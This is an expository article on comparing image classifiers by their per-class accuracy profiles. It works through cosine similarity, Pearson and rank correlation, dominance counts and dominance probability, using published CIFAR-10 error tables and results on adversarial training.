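# Comparing image classifiers by their per-class errors, and what shared failures say about shared features

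## What a class profile is and why models are compared by it

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Researchers usually grade it by its accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly. They can also compute accuracy for each class separately, and the resulting list is the model's class profile on that test set. Some authors use error rates instead, where the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

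Two models with the same overall accuracy can have very different class profiles, and for some uses the profile matters more than the overall accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is accurate on average but still dangerous because "human" is one of its weak classes. Researchers also use profiles to study what neural networks learn. Networks with quite different designs tend to do poorly on the same classes when trained on the same images, and some researchers have concluded that these networks rely on similar properties of the images.

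### From scores to a profile

Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the network's settings, called weights, on images with known labels until the outputs mostly match the labels. For each image, the last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the final numbers are positive and sum to one. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest one.

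Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is anywhere among the five highest-scoring classes. The ImageNet challenge, an annual object recognition competition that began in 2010, used top-5 because annotators had given each image only one label, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and top-1 would count the answer "apple" as an error. The organisers also tried a hierarchical score, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All the scores ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5.

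That agreement concerns overall error, but a class profile can depend heavily on which rule is used. Suppose a model cannot tell two similar breeds apart but always ranks both near the top. Both classes will have poor top-1 accuracy and excellent top-5 accuracy, so readers need to know the rule to interpret the profile. On a test set with ten classes, the top-5 rule is nearly useless because five random guesses would include the right class half the time.

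The overall accuracy is an average of the entries in the profile. If a test set has *k* classes, with n₁ images of the first class, n₂ of the second and so on, N images in all, and if the model's class accuracies are a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, then its overall accuracy is

A = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + nₖaₖ) / N

When every class has the same number of test images, this is the plain mean of the profile. Otherwise the commoner classes weigh more.

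An invented example shows how much the average can leave out. Two models sort images into three classes, with 100 test images in each.

| Class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70% | 90% |
| Dog | 80% | 90% |
| Ship | 96% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 82% |

Both models label 246 of the 300 images correctly. Model A's profile is (70, 80, 96) and Model B's is (90, 90, 66), so B does better on two of the three classes. B is the better choice for sorting photographs of pets, and A is the better choice for watching a harbour.

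A profile is itself a summary of something larger, the confusion matrix. This is a table that counts how often images of each true class receive each predicted class. Model A's might look like this:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Dog | 18 | 80 | 2 |
| Ship | 2 | 2 | 96 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Dividing each diagonal entry by its row total gives the class profile. The other entries count the wrong answers, and here they show that most of the missed cats were labelled as dogs. The profile omits that information. If Model A had labelled all 30 of its missed cats as ships, its profile would still be (70, 80, 96).

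Real profiles can be very uneven. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best top-5 accuracy of any entry to the 2012–2014 contests. This composite, which is more accurate than any single entry, averaged 94.6%, but its accuracy ranged from 100% on 121 classes to 59% on the worst. The hard classes included shiny or transparent objects ("hook", "water bottle"), a material ("velvet") and a scene that varies a lot from picture to picture ("restaurant"). Natural objects averaged 97.0% and man-made ones 92.8%. Some kinds of class remained harder than others even with the best of dozens of systems chosen for each class, which suggests that part of a profile comes from the classes rather than the model.

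### The test sets

Five test sets recur in the work on class profiles.

| Test set | Contents | Classes | Test images | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 10,000 | about 900 to 1,100 |
| SVHN | House numbers from street photographs | 10 | 26,032 | roughly 1,600 to 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
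| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs of many kinds of thing | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | Photographs from the web | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |

Only the two digit sets have classes of unequal size. In SVHN (Street View House Numbers), the most common digit makes up 20% of the test images and the rarest 6%, according to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020). A drop of ten percentage points in a model's accuracy on either digit looks equally large in the class profile, but it lowers overall accuracy by two points for the most common digit and by 0.6 points for the rarest.

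CIFAR-10 has exactly 1,000 test images of each class, according to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, a page by Krizhevsky, who made the dataset with two colleagues. He describes the classes as mutually exclusive: "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither "truck" nor "automobile". Even so, a cat and a dog can look very much alike at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five, one of which consists of "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". Researchers can use this grouping to check whether errors stay among related classes.

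ImageNet is much larger, with over 14 million images in 2014. In this field the name usually means the subset used in the ImageNet competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Since 2012 those classes have included 120 dog breeds. The organisers withheld the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers commonly test on the validation set, as Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) did for most experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The validation set has 50 images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10.

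### Networks and features

Most of the models compared come from three families. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network that adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and each layer updates the description of each patch with information from all the others.

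Convolutional networks took over the ImageNet challenge in 2012, when one of them won with a top-5 error of 16.4%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error of 26.2%. By 2014 the best error was 6.7%. Much of the evidence about class profiles concerns convolutional networks, including residual ones. Because these networks have related designs, similar profiles in two of them are less surprising than similar profiles in a convolutional network and a transformer would be.

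A feature here is a property of the input that a model detects and uses for its decision. It may be one that a person would not think of. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, looked for the image patches that contributed most to each class in their networks. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. The networks identified book jackets by the text on the cover and confused them with other things that carry text, such as T-shirts and websites.

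Cases like the book jackets explain why someone would look to errors for evidence about features. Two networks that rely on printed text should make the same kind of mistake. Inferring a shared feature from a shared mistake is much less reliable. Two networks might both misclassify a photograph of a T-shirt with a slogan, one because of the lettering and the other because the shirt lies flat and fills the frame.

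Some of the claims about shared features concern a special kind of training. An attacker can often change an image so slightly that a person would not notice and still make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training is training on such altered images, so that the network learns to resist the changes. It has two nested steps. For each training image, an attack searches for the small change that most increases the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. In symbols, training seeks the weights θ that minimise the average over the training images of

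max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where x is an image, y its label and L the loss, and where the maximum runs over all changes δ up to a fixed size. The protection has a price. In one experiment by Benz and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a residual network with ordinary training had an accuracy of 92.9% on unaltered images, and one with adversarial training had 78.9%.

A robust feature is one that still predicts the class after small adversarial changes to the image. Benz and colleagues take the idea from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argued that images also contain non-robust features, which help predict the class but can indicate the wrong class after a slight change. Adversarial training should push a network towards robust features, because the attack keeps making the non-robust ones misleading.

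### Where the comparison came from

Papers that introduce a new network rarely report its accuracy on each class, as *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* (2020) points out, because researchers want to improve the overall figure. ImageNet's object-detection contest, in which systems had to locate objects as well as name them, was an early exception to judging by the average. The team that came first on the most object classes won.

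Brendel and Bethge compared class errors for a different purpose. They had built a family of networks, the BagNets, that score small patches of an image separately and average the results, ignoring where each patch lies. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. This raised the possibility that standard networks, too, mostly add up local evidence and take little account of an object's overall shape. To find out, they had to compare how different networks make decisions. They acknowledged that the field had no good measure of distance between networks, so they made several comparisons. For class errors, they plotted one network's top-5 results on each ImageNet class against another's, and did the same with two closely related standard networks for reference. They judged from the plots that the errors were "fairly consistent between models", but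 did not quantify the similarity.

Benz and colleagues made the class profile, a side issue in that paper, their main subject. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, they had seen large differences in accuracy between classes, although every class had the same number of training images. They then wrote a proposal setting out their questions, datasets and networks before they ran the main experiments, and published it with the results, making only small corrections to the language. In the proposal, they said they would conclude that the unevenness has little to do with architecture if the classes that were weak in one network were also weak in another.

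The authors did not specify in the proposal how to measure whether two profiles are alike. In the results section, they used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The scores were high for most pairs of networks, and on ImageNet they were higher among adversarially trained networks than among ordinary ones. From these scores, they concluded that the weak classes are due to the dataset, with cats doing badly because they resemble dogs. They also suggested that adversarially trained networks "seem to learn similar robust features".

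These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If cats are hard for every network because they look like dogs, two networks could have matching class profiles and still use different features to separate the two animals. It is also unclear how high the cosine between two profiles must be to be informative, since all accuracies are positive and networks worth comparing get most images right. We therefore have to ask separately how similar the class profiles of different networks are and what that similarity implies about the networks' features.

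## Measuring profile similarity with the cosine

The threshold for a meaningful profile similarity depends on which numbers go into the two vectors. For the same two networks and test images, one choice gives a cosine of 0.9996 and another gives 0.755.

### The procedure

To compare two models, a researcher runs both on the same test set, scores them by the same rule, such as top-1, and lists their class accuracies in the same order. The researcher can use these accuracies directly, convert them to error rates, or centre them by subtracting each model's mean class accuracy from its entries.

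The last step is to take the cosine of the two lists. For profiles x and y with *k* classes, the formula is

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₖyₖ) / (√(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₖ²) × √(y₁² + y₂² + … + yₖ²))

The numerator is large when the two profiles have their large entries in the same places. The denominator is the product of the profiles' lengths, with each profile treated as an arrow from the origin. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Accuracies and error rates are never negative, so their cosines lie between 0 and 1. Centred profiles contain negative entries and can have a negative cosine.

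### A worked example

Bennett and Min, who wrote *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same training settings and published the error rate of each network on each class. In percent, the rates were:

| Class | VGG16 | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet161 | MobileNet_V2 | Inception_V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 7.7 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
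| Car | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Bird | 7.7 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Cat | 15.2 | 18.9 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| Deer | 6.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Dog | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Frog | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Horse | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Ship | 3.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Truck | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
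| Mean | 6.43 | 7.88 | 7.34 | 7.25 | 7.01 | 6.73 |

The networks are about equally accurate overall. Bennett and Min name Inception_V3 as the best, with an accuracy of 93.3%, but their own table lists VGG16 at 93.6%.

For VGG16 and MobileNet_V2, multiplying the error rates class by class and adding up the products gives 7.7 × 7.9 + 3.4 × 3.3 + … + 3.6 × 4.7 = 547.95. The squares of VGG16's error rates add up to 546.67, so its profile has a length of 23.38. MobileNet_V2's squares add up to 615.87, so its profile has a length of 24.82. The cosine of the error rates is therefore 547.95 / (23.38 × 24.82), or 0.944.

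With accuracies in place of error rates, VGG16's profile begins 92.3, 96.6, 92.3 and MobileNet_V2's begins 92.1, 96.7, 94.0. The products now add up to 87,107.95 and the lengths are 296.12 and 294.27, so the cosine is 0.9996. Here are the results for three pairs of networks, including those for centred profiles:

| Pair | Accuracies | Error rates | Centred profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 and ResNet50 | 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.971 |
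| VGG16 and MobileNet_V2 | 0.9996 | 0.944 | 0.755 |
| ResNet50 and MobileNet_V2 | 0.9993 | 0.924 | 0.647 |

These pairs include the most and least similar of the 15 pairs that the six networks form. Computed from accuracies, all 15 cosines fall between 0.9993 and 0.9999, so every one rounds to 1.00 at two decimals. Computed from centred profiles, they range from 0.65 to 0.97.

### Why accuracies make every pair look alike

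The per-class accuracies of VGG16 and MobileNet_V2 all lie between 84% and 97%. Because the ten entries in each profile are similar in size, both vectors point almost exactly in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which represents equal accuracy on every class, and the cosine between them is close to 1. The differences between classes, which the comparison is meant to measure, change the vectors' directions only slightly.

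Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, worked out how much room this leaves. Their own subject was citation data, in which two researchers count as similar if the same papers cite both, but the algebra holds for any two lists of positive numbers. Let *n* be the number of entries. Let *a* be the sum of the first list's entries divided by its length, and let *b* be the same for the second list. Then

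cos = (ab + r × √(n − a²) × √(n − b²)) / n

where *r* is the Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two lists rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. If all the entries in a list are equal, a² equals *n* and the square root vanishes. When the entries are nearly equal, the square root is tiny and *r* has hardly any influence on the cosine.

For the accuracies of VGG16 and MobileNet_V2, the formula becomes

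cos = 0.9985 + 0.0015 × r

If the two networks' per-class errors kept their averages and spreads but were uncorrelated, the cosine would be 0.9985. If they were perfectly negatively correlated, it would still be 0.997. A cosine of 0.9996 is therefore weak evidence of similarity, even though it is close to 1.

Error rates are better because they vary more in proportion to their size. VGG16's error rate on cats is more than four times its error rate on cars, whereas its accuracy on cars is only 1.14 times its accuracy on cats. The formula for the error rates of the same pair is

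cos = 0.777 + 0.222 × r

so unrelated profiles would have a cosine of 0.777. The observed 0.944 is well above that, but a reader who took 0 as the score for unrelated profiles would be badly misled.

No single cut-off can fix this, because *a* and *b* differ from profile to profile. In one of the citation datasets that Egghe and Leydesdorff analysed, a correlation of zero could correspond to a cosine anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.22. For VGG16 and MobileNet_V2, a correlation of zero corresponds to a cosine of 0.777 if the profiles list the networks' mistakes, or 0.9985 if they list their successes.

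### Centring and the Pearson correlation

Centring removes the problem at its source. Write x̄ for the mean of the first profile and ȳ for the mean of the second. Putting the centred entries into the cosine formula gives

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × √Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where Σ means the sum over all classes. This is the definition of the Pearson correlation, so the cosine of two centred profiles and the Pearson correlation across classes are the same number. In geometric terms, centring takes away the part of each arrow that points along (1, 1, …, 1) and leaves only the tilt.

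Centring also makes the cosine the same whether the researcher starts from accuracies or error rates. A class that is 3 points above the mean accuracy is 3 points below the mean error, so switching from one to the other changes the sign of every centred entry in both profiles, and the two minus signs cancel in each product.

For VGG16 and MobileNet_V2, the centred accuracies, in percentage points, and their products are:

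| Class | VGG16 | MobileNet_V2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | −1.27 | −0.89 | 1.13 |
| Car | 3.03 | 3.71 | 11.24 |
| Bird | −1.27 | 1.01 | −1.28 |
| Cat | −8.77 | −3.59 | 31.48 |
| Deer | 0.03 | −0.89 | −0.03 |
| Dog | −3.27 | −8.59 | 28.09 |
| Frog | 2.83 | 2.31 | 6.54 |
| Horse | 3.03 | 2.11 | 6.39 |
| Ship | 2.83 | 2.51 | 7.10 |
| Truck | 2.83 | 2.31 | 6.54 |

The products add up to 97.2. The centred profiles have lengths of 11.54 and 11.16, so the profile similarity is 97.2 / (11.54 × 11.16), or 0.755. The two networks deviate from their means in the same direction for eight of the ten classes. The exceptions are birds and deer, where the deviations are small.

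Centring causes problems when a model's accuracy varies little between classes. If the accuracy were the same on every class, the centred profile would be all zeros and the cosine would be undefined. In *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with extra weight on whichever classes were doing badly. Its class accuracies ranged from 87.8% to 92.1%, compared with 86.2% to 96.9% after ordinary training. Cats were still the weakest class, but dogs went from below the average to above it. When the range is this narrow, a change of one or two points in a single class can alter the cosine considerably.

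The choice of classes matters too. Suppose the CIFAR-10 test set had ten more classes on which neither VGG16 nor MobileNet_V2 made a mistake. The cosine of the error rates would stay at 0.944, because the new classes would add only zeros to the sums. The Pearson correlation would rise from 0.755 to 0.909, because both networks would have much lower error rates on the new classes than on the original ten. Citation researchers have argued about this property. Egghe and Leydesdorff describe how Ahlgren, Jarneving and Rousseau objected in 2003 that adding zeros to two lists could lower their Pearson correlation, and suggested the cosine instead. For class profiles, the rise in the example reflects real agreement about which classes are easy. However, a correlation from a test set with many very easy classes is not directly comparable with one from a test set without them.

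### Which numbers Benz and colleagues used

Benz and colleagues reported a cosine of 0.64 for two networks on MNIST in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. This is too low to have come from raw accuracies. If every class accuracy of both networks lies between *p* and 1, the cosine is at least 2p / (1 + p²), which is 0.9987 for *p* = 0.95. A cosine of 0.64 would require at least one of the networks to have a class accuracy below about 36%, but networks like theirs typically classify around 99% of MNIST digits correctly.

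This does not prove that they centred the profiles. Error rates without centring could also give 0.64, if two networks made their few mistakes mostly on different digits. Benz and colleagues gave no formula for the vectors and no link to code, so we have to infer their method from the rest of their work. Some of their captions mention only class-wise accuracies, but the plots beside the cosines show each class's accuracy minus the mean. In their later paper on fairness, they defined this difference as "class-wise accuracy deviation". They most likely took the cosine of those deviations.

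If so, their scores are Pearson correlations, or very close to them. The scores differ slightly from Pearson correlations on MNIST and SVHN, where class sizes vary, so the overall accuracy is not exactly the mean of the class accuracies.

This reading makes the scores much easier to interpret. A correlation of 0.64 means that a straight line fitted to one profile accounts for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the other. The two MNIST networks would therefore have a noticeable but weak tendency to make more errors on the same digits. The high scores on other datasets are also more informative than they would be if they came from raw accuracies, where almost any pair of good networks has a cosine near 1.

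### How one hard class can drive the score

Large deviations have a disproportionate effect on the cosine, because the formula multiplies the two networks' deviations for each class. In Bennett and Min's table, cats are the hardest class for five of the six networks. VGG16 is 8.77 points less accurate on cats than on average, and ResNet50 is 11.02 points less accurate. The product of these two deviations is 96.6, which is nearly two thirds of the numerator, the sum of 152.1 over all ten classes.

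If the per-class errors of VGG16 and ResNet50 had the same averages and spreads but zero correlation across the nine classes other than cats, their profile similarity over all ten classes would still be 0.69. That is higher than the MNIST score of 0.64, and it would reflect only that both networks are bad at cats.

These two networks do agree about the other nine classes. Their correlation is 0.923 without cats, compared with 0.971 for all ten classes. Recalculating the score without the hardest class is quick and worth doing whenever there are only ten classes. The cat class is likely to matter in many CIFAR-10 comparisons. *GF-Score* (2026), which rates how well models withstand adversarial changes to images of each class, found that "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models.

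A hard class can also lower the score. Without cats, the correlation between VGG16 and MobileNet_V2 rises from 0.755 to 0.858. MobileNet_V2 is the only network in the table that does worse on dogs (15.6% error) than on cats (10.6%). Swapping only those two error rates would raise the correlation to 0.968.

So nearly all of the apparent difference between these networks is in which of two similar animals, cats or dogs, they misclassify more often. The sum of the cat and dog error rates is similar, at 24.9 points for VGG16 and 26.2 for MobileNet_V2. In all six networks, most misclassified cats were labelled as dogs, and vice versa. A network that slightly favours "cat" when it is unsure will miss fewer cats and more dogs. Two networks could therefore use much the same features and still have a low profile similarity because they differ in this tendency.

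A single class has less influence when there are more classes. To supply half of a centred profile's squared length, a class must have a deviation about 3 times the typical deviation of the others if there are ten classes, and about 32 times if there are 1,000. The cat class supplies more than half for both VGG16 and ResNet50. On ImageNet, no single class could come close to supplying half unless nearly all the others had almost the same accuracy.

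### Rank correlation

A common way to limit the influence of extreme classes is to replace the accuracies with ranks. The researcher orders each model's classes from hardest to easiest, numbers them from 1 to *k*, and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The result is Spearman's rank correlation. When no two classes are tied, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²) / (k(k² − 1))

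where dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that class *i* has for the two models.

This score is also used outside image recognition. *RealFin* (2026) tested ten language models on several classes of finance questions, ranked the classes by difficulty for each model, and averaged the rank correlations over all 45 pairs of models. The average was 0.91, so the models largely agreed on which kinds of question were hard. It does not measure how much harder some kinds were than others.

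For VGG16 and MobileNet_V2, the squared rank differences add up to 23.5, and the short formula gives 0.858. The exact value is 0.854, because the table has ties (VGG16 has an error rate of 3.6% on frogs, ships and trucks). For ResNet50 and MobileNet_V2 it is also 0.854, although their Pearson correlation is only 0.647. Cats and dogs again explain the difference. They are the two hardest classes for all three networks, so reversing their order moves each of them by a single rank. The Pearson correlation is much lower because ResNet50's error rate is 8.9 points higher on cats than on dogs, while MobileNet_V2's is 5 points higher on dogs.

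Ranks also exaggerate small gaps. Horses account for more than half of the 23.5 in the comparison of VGG16 and MobileNet_V2. They are tied with cars as VGG16's easiest class but are the sixth hardest of the ten for MobileNet_V2. Yet MobileNet_V2's error rates on horses, frogs, trucks and ships all lie between 4.5% and 4.9%. With 1,000 test images per class, four more correct answers on horses would have lowered their error rate to that of ships.

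### What the scores leave out

Each score stays the same under certain changes to a profile, and so cannot detect them.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Cosine of accuracies | Multiplying all of a model's accuracies by one factor |
| Cosine of error rates | Multiplying all of a model's error rates by one factor; adding classes on which neither model errs |
| Cosine of centred profiles (Pearson) | Raising or lowering all accuracies by the same number of points; stretching or shrinking all deviations from the mean by one factor |
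| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Any change that keeps the classes in the same order of difficulty |

The cosine does not change when all the deviations grow in proportion, and this matters most for adversarial training. In the later paper by Benz and colleagues, a residual network with ordinary training was 6.6 percentage points below its mean accuracy on its weakest class and 4.1 above it on its best. With adversarial training, the same design was 27.9 points below and 14.2 above. If all the deviations had grown in proportion, the profile similarity of the two networks would be exactly 1, even though accuracy on the weakest class was 86.2% with ordinary training and 51.9% with adversarial training. Anyone choosing between them would need to see the spread as well as the cosine.

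Profile similarity also doesn't reflect overall accuracy. A model that lost 20 points on every class would still have a profile similarity of 1 with the original. The score is therefore useful for checking whether a strong and a weak model have trouble with the same classes, but it can't show which model is better. VGG16 and ResNet50 have the most similar profiles of any pair in Bennett and Min's table, yet VGG16 is more accurate on nine of the ten classes.

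## Counting the classes on which one model beats another

Dominance counts are another way to compare two models. The dominance count of model A over model B is the number of classes on which A is more accurate. In Bennett and Min's CIFAR-10 table, VGG16 has a dominance count of 9 over ResNet50, and ResNet50 has a count of 1 over VGG16.

### Ties, margins and matrices

If two models are equally accurate on a class, neither wins it. The number of ties is therefore the number of classes minus both models' wins. *Warped-Linear Models for Time Series Classification* (2017) also counts ties as wins for neither classifier, but compares classifiers across datasets instead of classes. Another option is to split the ties evenly between the two models, as *Oblique and rotation double random forest* (2021) does before testing whether one classifier wins more datasets than chance would explain.

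The strict count treats a lead of one image as a win. To avoid this, a researcher can set a minimum margin and treat any smaller lead as a tie. A margin of one percentage point changes the CIFAR-10 counts noticeably:

| Pair | Any lead counts | Lead must exceed 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 against ResNet50 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 0, 4 ties |
| VGG16 against MobileNet_V2 | 7 to 3 | 5 to 2, 3 ties |

A margin can also come from the data. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) scores neural networks on 30 algorithms. It counts one model as outperforming another on an algorithm if the first model's mean score minus one standard deviation is above the other's mean. The rule ignores the standard deviation of the lower-scoring model, so a model with erratic results can lose by chance.

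With more than two models, the counts form a matrix. Here each entry is the number of CIFAR-10 classes on which the network in the row beats the network in the column:

| | VGG16 | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet161 | MobileNet_V2 | Inception_V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet50 | 1 | – | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 3 | 5 | – | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| DenseNet161 | 3 | 7 | 4 | – | 5 | 4 |
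| MobileNet_V2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Inception_V3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | – |

The only tie is between GoogLeNet and MobileNet_V2, on ships.

VGG16 wins a majority of classes against every other network, but the order lower down is less clear. GoogLeNet beats DenseNet161 on six classes, yet DenseNet161 has slightly higher overall accuracy (92.75% against 92.66%) because it wins the other four by larger margins. Counts do not always produce a ranking, because they can form a cycle. Suppose three models have accuracies of (70, 80, 90), (80, 90, 70) and (90, 70, 80) on three classes. The second beats the first on two classes, the third beats the second on two, and the first beats the third on two.

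### Why similar profiles can give a lopsided count

VGG16 and ResNet50 have a profile similarity of 0.971 and a dominance count of 9 to 1. VGG16 and MobileNet_V2 have less similar profiles (0.755) but a more even count, 7 to 3. Two models can have similar profiles and a lopsided count because profile similarity measures whether they do badly on the same classes, while the dominance count measures on how many classes each does better than the other.

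The number of classes on which one model beats another depends on how large its average lead is compared with how much that lead varies between classes. VGG16's lead over ResNet50 averages 1.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.14, so it rarely falls below zero. Its lead over MobileNet_V2 averages only 0.58 points, with a standard deviation of 2.52, and ranges from 5.9 points on dogs to −4.6 on cats.

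High similarity doesn't guarantee a lopsided count, however. If one model has per-class accuracies of (88, 89, 91, 92) and another has (86, 88, 92, 94), the second model's deviations from its mean are exactly twice the first's. Their profile similarity is therefore 1, but each model wins two classes. If the second model were one point better than the first on every class, the similarity would still be 1, but the count would be 4 to 0.

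### Published counts of classes won

In their 2020 study of class-wise accuracy, Benz and colleagues compared profiles only by cosine. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) added a class count in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, which compared vision transformers and convolutional networks with MLP-Mixers, models that use neither convolution nor attention. They printed a matrix of these counts beside a matrix of cosines but didn't name the count.

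Under an attack that alters images to cause errors, the transformers and Mixers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on more than 945 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each of the 50 validation images per class, the attack searched in 20 steps for a harmful change, altering each colour value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Much of that result follows from the difference in average robustness. On a separate set of ImageNet-like images, the same attack succeeded on 60% to 67% of images against the main transformers and Mixers, and on 86% to 94% against the convolutional networks. With a gap of at least 19 points, the convolutional networks were unlikely to do better on many classes. The result also depends on attack strength. When the researchers limited the changes to 0.1, the attack succeeded on 41.1% of images against the larger Mixer but only 35.8% against ResNet-50.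 They also warned that the models differed in more than architecture. Some of the transformers, for example, had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

When two models are about equally accurate overall, comparing them class by class is more informative. *Classifier comparison using precision* (2016) compares two networks that separate cats from dogs, with overall accuracies of 90.76% and 90.88%. Each network has the higher precision on one of the two classes. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to that class, so this is not quite a comparison of class profiles.

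### Dominance on single images

The same idea applies to single images. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) define the dominance probability as the probability that the less accurate of two models classifies an image correctly and the more accurate one gets it wrong. If it is zero, the more accurate model gets every image right that the less accurate one does, and they say that it dominates the less accurate model.

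Mania and Sra used this measure in place of model similarity, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong. Let the accuracies be μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ ≤ μ₂, and let D be the dominance probability. The weaker model alone is right with probability D. The stronger model alone must then be right with probability D + (μ₂ − μ₁), since otherwise the accuracies would not differ by μ₂ − μ₁. Adding these two cases and subtracting from 1 gives

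similarity = 1 − (μ₂ − μ₁) − 2D

Suppose two ImageNet models have accuracies of 70% and 76%. If their errors were independent, D would be 0.70 × 0.24 = 0.168 and the similarity would be 0.604. Mania and Sra cite earlier measurements in which similarities on ImageNet were about 0.25 higher than independence would give. An increase of that size would raise the similarity to 0.854 and lower D to 0.043.

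D was below 0.09 for every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. Among 30 CIFAR-10 models, D was below 0.08 for every pair and no higher than 0.04 for most.

How strongly these figures indicate shared errors depends on the models' accuracies. Two ImageNet models with 76% accuracy and independent errors would have a D of 0.18, twice the largest value observed, so low values for such pairs are strong evidence of shared errors. But accuracies in the study ranged from 21% to 83%. If errors were independent, a pair at those two extremes would have a D of only 0.21 × 0.17 = 0.036, and two CIFAR-10 models with 93% accuracy would have a D of only 0.065. Mania and Sra also observed that D falls as the accuracy gap grows, and took this to mean that better models dominate weaker ones more fully. Independent errors would also produce a decline, because a weaker model has fewer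 correct answers.

A model can beat another on every class and still miss images that the other gets right. Suppose a test set has 100 cats and 100 dogs. Model A is right on the first 80 images of each class, and Model B is right on the last 70. A beats B by ten percentage points on both classes, but B correctly classifies all 40 images that A misses, so D is 0.20. If B were right on the first 70 images of each class instead, D would be zero, but the class profiles and the dominance count would stay the same.

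The published error rates for VGG16 and ResNet50 allow a similarly wide range for D. ResNet50 gets four more cars right than VGG16, so D must be at least 0.0004. VGG16 makes 643 errors on the 10,000 images, so D can be at most 0.0643. The table is compatible with both almost complete dominance and no shared errors. However, a model that is right on every image its rival gets right cannot do worse than it on any class.

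Weaker models sometimes have an advantage in certain classes. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (2023) measures the dominance probability, which is the share of images that the weaker of two pretrained models gets right and the stronger gets wrong. This share was still high when the weaker model was up to 20% less accurate, and the images came disproportionately from groups of related classes.

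### Dominance and linear trends

Mania and Sra wanted to explain why models' accuracies on new test sets were close to a linear function of their accuracies on the original ones. Recht and colleagues had found this pattern when they collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on which every model's accuracy fell.

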